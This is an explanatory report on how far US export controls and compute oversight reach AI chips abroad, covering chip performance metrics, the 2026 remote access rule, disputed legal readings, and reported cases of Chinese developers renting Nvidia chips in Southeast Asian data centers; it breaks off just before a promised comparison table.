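# Offshore cloud access and smuggled chips: how far one country can oversee AI computing abroad

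## What compute oversight is and how developers abroad get their chips

Compute oversight means monitoring chips, data centers and cloud services to learn who can train large AI models, and attaching duties to that access. "Compute" is short for computing power. The United States is the main case because a US company, Nvidia, designs most of the processors that AI developers want, and because the US government restricts their export. These restrictions began in October 2022, when the government barred sales of the most capable processors to Chinese organizations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

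A US regulator can write to the operator of a data center in the United States and expect an answer. Oversight is harder abroad, where the chips are under another government's law, the operator may be foreign, and the customer may be in a third country. Chinese firms that are barred from buying advanced US chips have rented them in Southeast Asia, and US prosecutors have charged people with smuggling chips into China. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, would have licensed chip exports worldwide by country tier, but BIS never enforced it. Its remote access rule, which covers renting chips, took effect on November 19, 2026.

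### Why training takes so many chips

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and the code that applies them. A training run sets the weights. The computer gives the network a stretch of text, compares the network's guess at the next word with the actual next word, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a huge body of data. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal part.

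*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the FLOP used for notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, while performance per dollar doubled only every two years or so. Developers made up the difference by using more chips and spending more money.

A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip for training and running AI models, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster of 25,000 H100s averaging half their peak speed would need about three months.

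Each of those chips holds part of the model or the data, and they must exchange results throughout the run, so slow connections leave expensive chips idle. Developers therefore pack the chips close together and join them with fast networks. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running a copy of the finished model takes only a few. Compute oversight is therefore much better at finding the places where someone could train a large model than at finding everyone who uses one.

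### The chokepoint argument

Besides chips, a developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are information, so once someone publishes or leaks them, they are easy to copy and no authority can call them back. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. The same is true of trained models. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly published models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

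A chip is a physical object that can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, gave the standard argument for why this makes AI computing possible to oversee, though they credit T. Hwang with raising the theme in 2018. They name four properties. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning their holder can keep others from using them. They are quantifiable because anyone can count them and measure their speed. The fourth property is that very few companies make them.

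Because a few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips, a government can influence AI computing beyond its borders. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data center graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI work. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. One Dutch company, ASML, built all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A production stage that everyone depends on and few firms control is called a chokepoint, and a rule that binds those firms reaches nearly every buyer in the world. Only Nvidia of these three is American, so US influence over the other two depends on diplomacy and on export rules that cover foreign factories using US technology.

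Sastry and colleagues acknowledged limits to compute oversight. A government could find most large data centers from satellite images, but an operator could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centers mix AI with other work. Finding a data center also doesn't reveal which customer is training what there. To learn that, a government needs the operator to keep records and hand them over, which raises privacy and commercial secrecy problems.

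Two and a half years later Barnett still found production extremely concentrated, and he judged new chips considerably easier to track than chips already sold. Most of the world's AI computing power also remained in relatively few large data centers. His worries lie elsewhere:

- Smuggled chips leave no formal records for investigators to follow.
- Better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability, by estimates that run from threefold to sixtyfold a year. After two years, what once took 10^26 FLOP would take a ninth of that at the slow end and one part in 3,600 at the fast end.
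- Researchers are working on distributed training, which spreads one run over several smaller clusters, each perhaps too small to attract notice.
- Developers can now also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training.

China's effort to make its own chips is a further test of the argument.

Barnett's standard is demanding. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development, and a single hidden training run could defeat that goal. An authority that only wants to identify the largest developers has an easier job. Better algorithms help the owners of big clusters too, and as long as more computing power yields better models, the strongest developers have reason to keep building clusters that are hard to hide.

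### Seeing, denying and attaching duties

Policy debates often treat three aims as one. An authority may want to see who has computing power and how much. It may want to deny computing power to particular countries, companies or uses. Or it may let someone have it but require them to check customers, keep records, report changes, or refrain from passing the chips on.

Sastry and colleagues divide the subject somewhat differently, into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility is the same as seeing. Allocation includes denying computing power but also providing it, as when a government pays for academic researchers' computing time. Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule, and both denial and duties depend on it.

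The aims can conflict. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses a sale, the buyer has no further reason to tell it anything and may turn to a rental company or a smuggler. If BIS approves the sale with conditions, it learns who is buying and how many chips, and may receive regular reports, but the buyer gets the chips. US policy has moved between these positions. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review, which allows conditional approvals.

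Denying developers computing power also works only if someone can see who is using it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three abilities that US export controls assume someone has: verifying who uses a chip and for what after it is sold, detecting diversion (the movement of a chip to a buyer, place or use that its export did not permit) through third countries, and stopping barred firms from getting equivalent power through the cloud. The controls provide none of these abilities.

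### How regulators measure a chip

BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP, to decide which chips its rules cover. TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The rate is doubled because each one counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits that store each value. Chips handle shorter numbers faster but less precisely, and multiplying by the length puts the fast and precise modes on one scale.

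For the H100, the starting point is NVIDIA's datasheet, which gives 1,979 trillion FLOP per second at 16 bits. That figure is double what the chip physically computes. As *Peak FLOPS*, a technical note on such ratings, explains, Nvidia doubles the number for cases in which half the values are zero and the chip can skip them. The real peak is 989.5 trillion FLOP per second, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates. The calculation is then:

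TPP = 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The 8-bit mode gives the same answer. It runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

TPP describes speed, whereas FLOP describes work done. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, connect the two with a formula that a cloud company could apply to each customer:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

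Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. The distinction between peak and actual speed matters because the 2026 remote access rule sets its threshold in "aggregate TPP", the summed total processing performance of a group of chips. The rule requires a license for chips bound for a foreign data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. National Law Review (2026) converts the threshold into 758 H100s.

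At half their peak speed, 758 H100s would do about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days and would need more than eight years to reach 10^26. The threshold is therefore well below the size of a cluster that could train a leading model from scratch in a reasonable time. Better algorithms will narrow that gap. Even at the slow end of Barnett's range, three years of progress would let the same 758 chips match the result of a 10^26 FLOP run done today in under four months.

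The TPP formula omits memory size, memory speed and the links between chips, all of which affect how well a cluster trains a large model.

### Four ways to get computing power

A developer outside the United States can get computing power in four ways, and each leaves a different trail.

| Route | What a US authority could learn | From whom | What tends to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought lawfully | Buyer, quantity, stated destination; for licensed sales, aggregate TPP | License applicants, exporters' shipment filings, distributors and resellers | Later resale; how many chips are on site today |
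| US-designed chips rented in a third country | The data center's customers, their owners, and the computing time each one uses | Chip sellers, data center operators, cloud billing records | What the customer computes; use split among several providers |
| Smuggled chips | Mismatches between sales records and the chips actually on site | Sellers, inspectors, informants, court cases | The final user and the total number |
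| Chips made without US permission | Who ordered a chip design, if a cooperating factory made it | Chip factories and packaging firms outside China; intelligence | Production inside China |

Lawful purchases leave the most records. According to the copy of the EAR at CustomsMobile, an applicant for a license to export AI chips must submit the purchase order and the total aggregate TPP, and BIS generally limits the license to the quantity ordered. The exporter also files shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all read them. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds now. The records also become sparser as chips are resold. A few big distributors sell mostly through a scattered network of small resellers, and Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does unless Nvidia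 has "knowledge" of a planned diversion.

A developer who rents computing power may not appear in any export record. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using chips in someone else's data center, typically for a fee, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. BIS had earlier advised that selling such access fell outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the user. The 2026 remote access rule instead applies to the sale of the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS now expects sellers to obtain records of the foreign data center's know-your-customer checks, which cover who its customers are and who owns them. BIS therefore learns about the renter indirectly, through the seller and the data center operator.

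Billing and allocation logs would provide more information, since they can be used to estimate each customer's FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report these totals twice a year. They acknowledge that a customer could split its work among several companies, so they want providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

With smuggled chips, an authority has to work from discrepancies. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of an inspector who has no serial numbers but knows roughly how many chips a customer bought. If the building could not hold that many, someone has probably broken the rules. They consider checking export documents alone a weak tool, because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind layers of companies.

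The fourth route covers chips that a barred firm designs for itself and has made abroad, and chips that factories in China produce. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on the factories for information about the first kind. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for chip factories and for the firms that package and test chips, and factories must now send BIS quarterly reports on certain chip designers who place orders with them. A factory in China that works for a Chinese designer doesn't send BIS these reports, so US officials have to estimate its output from outside.

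## Working out which chips and firms abroad the law can reach

US export law reaches a chip in another country only through a connection with the United States. The connection may come from the chip itself, for example because a factory made it with American tools, or from the buyer, the use, or the company that rents it out. BIS first asks whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning that US export rules apply to it, and then whether the particular sale needs a license. Many items that are subject to the EAR need no license.

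Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese owners fills a data center with Nvidia servers, which a supplier ships straight from Taiwan. It rents them to an AI developer in Shenzhen, whose engineers log in over the internet. The developer would need a US license to buy the same servers, but these servers never enter China.

### Connections through the chip

The simplest connection is origin. The EAR cover US-made goods wherever they are, and all goods while they are in the United States. A US-made server therefore stays under BIS's rules when its first buyer in Singapore resells it to someone in Dubai. Origin alone doesn't cover most AI chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and being designed in the United States doesn't make them US-origin goods.

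To reach those chips, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that factories abroad make with US technology or software. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) has a table of the rule's several versions, listing for each the US technology or software used, the foreign product, and the destination or user. The national security version also covers a product if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is itself the product of US technology. The version for AI chips works similarly, so American machines in a Taiwanese factory can be enough to bring its chips under the rule.

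For an AI chip the test has three parts:

1. The chip is powerful enough to be on the control list.
2. Its designer or factory used the specified US software, technology or equipment.
3. It is going to a place or buyer within the rule's geographic scope.

BIS has widened that scope twice. In October 2023, it extended the scope from China and Macau to a longer list of countries that raise security, missile or arms embargo concerns, according to a law firm's note, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. The rule also began to cover firms headquartered in the embargoed countries wherever they operated. The AI Diffusion Rule then made the scope worldwide, and BIS kept this part when it rescinded most of the rest, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. Before 2025, a chip shipped directly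 from Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned buyer could fall outside the AI chip version.

The foreign direct product rule covers chips even when neither the designer nor the factory is American, so BIS can set requirements for foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers. It does not cover chips from factories that have replaced their US technology. Its wording can cover factories in China that still use American machines, but BIS has little ability to inspect them.

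A foreign-made product generally becomes subject to the EAR once controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value, or 10% if it is bound for one of a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. This "de minimis" test covers a foreign server whose expensive parts are American, but not one in which American parts account for little of the price. According to Morrison Foerster, there is no minimum share of US content for the data centers that the 2026 remote access rule covers.

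### Connections through the buyer, the use and the provider

A license requirement based on destination is the easiest to apply because the country is on the shipping papers. It covers every buyer in a listed country, including harmless ones, but misses companies that buy chips in an unlisted country and then ship them elsewhere or run them there for someone else. Malaysia was not on the list until the 2026 rule added it and four other countries.

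The headquarters test closes part of that gap. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send AI chips to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the company operates. A Shenzhen firm therefore can't avoid the rules by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the EAR, so exporters were unsure whether it still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that the requirement still applied. BIS added that, until further notice, the guidance did not require genuine data center operators acting consistently with the EAR to stop using or servicing chips. Because the test is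 based on corporate parents, it can miss a company that has Chinese customers or a Chinese minority shareholder but no Chinese parent.

End-use controls require a license when an exporter has "knowledge" that the buyer will put an item to a forbidden use, such as missile development. Knowledge includes being aware that a forbidden use is highly probable. These controls can apply in any country. However, AI chips are general-purpose, the seller rarely sees what runs on them, and the buyer can change the use after delivery.

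The last connection is the provider's nationality. Some rules bind "US persons", meaning US citizens, permanent residents and companies, whatever goods they handle. BIS (2009), an advisory opinion on cloud computing, explained that a US provider would need a license if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. These rules can therefore cover a service that involves no export of goods, but they apply only to a short list of activities and don't bind foreign providers. The Treasury's sanctions may separately require a license for services to particular places or people.

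The table applies each connection to the Malaysian company as the rules stood just before the 2026 rule took effect.

| Connection | Facts in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Chips made in Taiwan and shipped directly | No connection |
| Foreign direct product rule | Factory uses US software and equipment | Chips are subject to the EAR |
| Share of US content | Servers assembled abroad | Depends on the value of the US parts; adds little, since the chips are already covered |
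| Destination | Malaysia | License required only under the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule |
| Headquarters | Malaysian buyer, Chinese customer | No license for the buyer's own sake; disputed whether the chips are "for" the customer |
| End use | Training a commercial AI model | No license unless the seller knows of a forbidden use |
| Provider's nationality | Malaysian | Rules for US persons do not apply |

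If a US company ran the data center, the last row would change, but only for the weapons-related and similar work listed in the rules for US persons. US law could therefore apply to the servers but not to the rental.

### Why renting fell outside the rules

BIS answers companies' questions about the EAR in letters called advisory opinions. In October 2008 a company asked about selling computing capacity over the internet. BIS replied on January 13, 2009 that this was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships the user no goods, software or technology. The answer would be different if the provider also sent controlled software or non-public technical instructions to the user. BIS also said that a provider does not become the "exporter" of a customer's results merely by running the machines, because the customer gets the main benefit when the data leaves the country.

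BIS also told the company that it did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, so a provider could lawfully rent to a Chinese developer without recording that it had done so.

In 2009, BIS also considered an existing limit on remote use. Companies could export some computers without a license on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even over a network. BIS decided that this condition was impractical for a cloud that pools many machines, and did not apply to one if nobody can tell which machine a given user is on. That reasoning fits large AI training runs poorly, because a developer who needs thousands of tightly connected chips for weeks will usually reserve an identifiable block of them.

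BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same view to software that customers run on a provider's server without downloading it. The lawyer Thomas M. DeButts (2014) noted that it was the third BIS opinion on cloud services. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, concludes, as most of the industry did, that before the 2026 rule US export controls did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves required a license.

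The opinions offered less protection than that suggests. BIS wrote in 2009 that it had relied on the facts in the company's letter and that different facts could lead to different duties. It was interpreting its own regulations, which it can amend. Both opinions also predate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute BIS now works under, so neither settles what that act allows.

### The words "for an entity headquartered in" China

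BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the headquarters test in October 2023. Even where AI chips did not need a license based on destination alone, the rule required one if the chips were "for an entity that is headquartered in" Macau or a D:5 country, or for one whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. BIS gave the example of a cloud or data server provider headquartered in China with premises elsewhere.

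Lawyers disagreed over whether the Malaysian company's servers were "for" its customer in Shenzhen. On the narrow reading, chips are for the company that acquires and runs them. BIS's example fits this reading, because the Chinese company in it is the cloud provider, not the cloud provider's customer. The new wording also left the 2009 opinion in place. BIS's conduct at the time also supports the narrow reading. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that BIS was asking for public comments on access to cloud services for developing AI models, one of the topics the October 2023 rules had not fully addressed.

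The broad reading relies on the word "for", which can cover more than delivery. If a Malaysian company orders 5,000 chips to fill a contract with one Shenzhen developer, it is natural to say it bought them for that developer. The October 2023 changes to the foreign direct product rule covered products "to or for" such firms, which suggests that "for" adds something to "to". But a shared data center buys chips for all its customers at once, and the quoted words don't say how large a customer's share must be for the chips to count as bought for that customer. BIS set a threshold in November 2026, at more than 50% of a data center's computing power, and claimed that the 2023 rule had always covered renting above that share.

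The law firms that wrote about this claim doubted it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention delivering computing power as a service, and that Chinese companies appeared free to rent the use of chips they could not buy. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deals contestable. Such firms advise companies that could face penalties under the broad reading, but their view is still the better one for an ordinary cloud with a few Chinese customers among many. BIS has a stronger argument where someone built the data center for a single Chinese tenant and the chip seller knew it.

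### The 2024 proposals to identify customers and report training runs

BIS also tried to learn about renters without treating renting as an export. In January 2024 it proposed that US cloud infrastructure companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep records of them, and require foreign resellers of their services to do the same. The companies would also have reported to the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model that might help with malicious cyber activity. The customer checks came from an order President Trump signed under emergency powers in January 2021, and the reports on AI training from President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

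A rule that BIS proposed in September 2024 would have required US companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations, and on clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry.

BIS had not finalized either proposal when Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty for developers and for the AI part of the cloud proposal, but it did not affect the separate 2021 order on customer checks. A year later, Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat from Rhode Island, complained in the House that there were no clear or consistent safeguards against remote access to American chips.

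Neither proposal would have fully covered the example. The Malaysian company owns its servers, so it would have had to check customers only if it resold a US provider's service. The Shenzhen developer would not have had to report its training run because it is not a US company. The cloud proposal would still have given US officials information about foreign developers who rent from US providers, which they lacked under the 2009 opinion.

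### Whether BIS may regulate a service

The 2026 rule reopened the question of whether BIS can regulate remote access to servers abroad, which the advisory opinions had let it avoid. ECRA lets BIS control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, as well as certain activities of US persons, mostly related to weapons. A Malaysian company that lets a customer log in to a server is not a US person, and the server does not move.

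WilmerHale doubts that the act reaches that far. In its reading, the 2026 rule appears to regulate both chip exports and a service that foreign companies provide. The firm also notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the agency power over remote access, apparently because BIS believed it needed the change. Representative Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the bill, told the House that under existing laws and regulations, physical export controls did not apply to remote access (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

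The argument for BIS is that it is still regulating chips, because its rule is an end-use control on hardware shipments, a kind of control BIS has long used. For chips already in place, BIS relies on the EAR's concept of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use within the same foreign country. On this view, a company that starts serving restricted customers on a large scale has transferred its servers to a new use, even if nobody has moved them. BIS (2026) presented the rule as aligning protections for remote access with existing controls on physical shipment.

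Statements by members of Congress in 2026 are weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. Amo, who also spoke for the bill, said only that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, which leaves room for implied authority. An agency may also ask for a clear power while believing it already has an arguable one. BIS has a stronger legal case for requiring a license for a new shipment than for telling a foreign operator to get one for servers it already has. If taking on a customer counts as transferring a server, BIS's power would seem to cover any use of a chip abroad.

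Courts may not settle this soon, because ECRA exempts BIS's actions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal regulations. The question may first come up when BIS tries to penalize a company and the company raises it as a defense.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can avoid part of the problem by attaching conditions to the licenses it grants. Its January 2026 policy on chips for China required customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. This works only for sales that need a license.

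### The Remote Access Security Act

The bill, H.R. 2683, would settle whether BIS has authority over remote access by adding it to the list of things BIS may control under ECRA. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed by the House, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction from a different location, through a network connection such as the internet or a cloud service. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, but the bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal cases. Commerce would have to keep the relevant committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

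The bill is broader and weaker than some of its supporters suggested. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau. But the definition applies to any foreign person, regardless of country. It also covers data centers in the United States, so BIS could use it to regulate their foreign customers.

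The Remote Access Security Act only gives BIS the power to act. It sets no threshold or deadline, so the Shenzhen developer could go on renting until BIS wrote a rule. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* likewise describes the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority, prompted by what many saw as a gap. *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement from the advocacy group FDD Action, overstates the bill's effect by claiming it would stop adversaries from reaching technology they are barred from acquiring physically.

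The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0. The full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record. *HR 2683 Passes in House* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) notes that all 22 votes against came from Republicans. Senator David McCormick had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. Bill trackers at The Lobby News and WTF Vote list both bills as referred to the Senate Banking Committee. The House bill had not become law as of November 18, 2026, according to WilmerHale. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

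## Finding out who rents chips in foreign data centers

The headquarters test did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced AI chips that another company owned, and many did so in Southeast Asia. In Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), data center specialist Chen Jingwei says Chinese internet companies have built data centers there for two years, both to serve local e-commerce and to get around the US export ban. Governments in the region encouraged them. Most of Malaysia's new data centers went to Johor, the state next to Singapore. The region has fairly cheap electricity and links to international submarine cables, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, a summary of Deutsche Welle reporting.

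The property firm Jones Lang LaSalle estimated that by mid-2025 Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had nearly 2,000 megawatts of data center capacity, about as much as London and Frankfurt together. *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that Mint also ran, cites the estimate.

### Who owns the building, the servers and the contract

A rental usually involves several companies:

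1. A server maker buys chips from Nvidia, builds them into servers and sells these to an operator, often a local cloud company.
2. The operator installs the servers in a building that it leases from a data center owner.
3. A Chinese developer signs a contract with the operator for a block of servers, sometimes through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia.
4. The developer's engineers send in training data, run the job over the network or on site, and take home the weights.

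The investment bank Natixis estimates that co-location, in which businesses rent space for their own servers in a shared building, accounts for 84% of data centers in the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia. In the United States, companies build 48% of data centers for themselves. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports both figures and describes the buildings' owners as US private equity firms, regional conglomerates and China-linked companies.

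Under this arrangement, the landlord may know who the tenant is but not which chips the tenant uses. Blackstone, Bain Capital, Warburg Pincus and General Atlantic all backed companies whose Malaysian data centers had ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as a tenant. Some did not know whether ByteDance was using high-end Nvidia chips there, because the data center companies neither own the chips nor rent them out. The Financial Times reported this in February 2025, and the report is available in Spanish as Cronicaweb's *Centros de datos respaldados por capital privado en EE. UU*. The server maker knows which chips it sold but may not know who logs in to them. Normally, only the operator knows both which chips are there and who uses them.

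Operators also have a financial reason to find tenants before they buy hardware. According to a cost model that Natixis cites, a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips funded mostly by debt must be rented out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. One fund manager in Malaysia lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers. When the customers are lined up before the sale, it is harder to argue that the seller could not have known whom the chips would serve.

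### Moving data in and weights out

The Wall Street Journal's investigation gives the fullest account of a trip abroad to train an AI model. In early March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. Before the trip, engineers in China had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because they knew large changes would be difficult once the data had left. The four travelers later returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights.

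The company chose suitcases because it thought an internet transfer could take months, which implies a slow connection. Sending 80 terabytes takes about 74 days at 100 megabits per second but about a week at 1 gigabit per second. Several hundred gigabytes of results would take less than a day even at the slower speed. Network capacity therefore limits sending data to a foreign data center much more than bringing results back, and an authority watching for large transfers would be more likely to notice the training data than the finished model.

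Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad also limit Chinese developers' use of rented chips in other countries. Delay on long connections is not a real barrier to training, because the fast links between a cluster's chips are all inside the building, and an engineer in Shenzhen only sends commands and reads progress reports. Delay would matter if a developer tried to combine chips in Johor and Jakarta for one ordinary training run. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that delay probably prevents Chinese developers from using rented chips abroad for large training runs. A reader disagreed, replying that the data restrictions matter more.

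The data restrictions make it difficult to train models abroad on Chinese users' records, or to send those users' questions abroad to be answered. They should be much less of a problem for a model trained on public text, or for a service whose users live outside China.

### Why developers accept the trouble

Chinese developers rent chips abroad mainly to get better hardware. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that people who build Chinese models repeatedly described Huawei's processors at the World AI Conference in Shanghai as about two generations behind the leading foreign chips. It concluded that training of leading Chinese models still relied largely on chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, through partners abroad. Renting is also safer than smuggling, which people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal had become harder by 2025,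 and Nvidia will not service a cluster of smuggled chips.

Chinese firms could just as lawfully rent from data centers in the United States. Tan suggests they prefer other countries because US authorities have more legal and practical means of collecting intelligence at home. He admits there is little information about how much Chinese firms rent inside the United States. If he is right, a rule covering only US cloud companies would miss most of the renting it was meant to find.

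### The best-documented cases

The developer that sent the hard drives had first used the Malaysian data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its suppliers began checking more strictly who used their chips, the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. The developer set one up in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. Both sides thought this might attract less scrutiny.

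The Journal relied on people involved in the trips and on a corporate registry document, so the evidence is fairly good, although it doesn't identify the developer or the exact chips. The US Commerce Department and Malaysia's trade ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions. Malaysia's government then said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Nvidia replied in general terms that the United States benefits when the world's cloud services run on American infrastructure. On the facts reported, the rental itself broke no US rule. In May 2025, two months after the trip, the US government warned American companies to take steps to keep customers from using US chips to train Chinese AI models.

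The known chain of sales is more complete for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker, which sold them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, but Aivres could still buy from Nvidia because it is American. The chips went into 32 racks in Jakarta, and INF Tech, which is not on the blacklist, used them to develop AI for finance and health, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*.

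The legality of INF Tech's rental is less certain than Tan suggests when he calls such rentals "perfectly legal". Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen* reports that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as the customer. On the broad reading of the word "for" in the 2023 rule, Indosat bought them for INF Tech. BIS had not publicly taken that position in 2025.

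ByteDance's arrangement is much larger. On March 12, 2026, the Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian operator, to install about 500 Blackwell systems containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. Reuters, relaying the report, put the likely cost at more than $2.5 billion and the value of Aolani's hardware at the time at only about $100 million. Aolani had rented H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

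The evidence comes from people familiar with the plans. It shows that an order was placed and partly paid for, but not that the chips were running. Nvidia said that it had no objection and that the deal complied with US export controls. Aolani, whose holding company is in the Cayman Islands, said that its customers do not own the chips, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Ownership was what mattered under the rules at the time.

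Much less is public about Alibaba. Tan reports that it and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, but he doesn't say how many chips Alibaba used or where in the region they were. Alibaba's cloud division has six data centers in Malaysia, but Alibaba may not have trained the models there. The headquarters test barred it from stocking them with newly bought advanced chips, so it would have had to use older ones or rent. Tan also reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s.

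The table compares the computing power in these cases. A chip's H100 equivalent (H100e) is its peak 8-bit speed divided by an H100's. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100e. The last column assumes all the chips work on one training run at half their peak speed.

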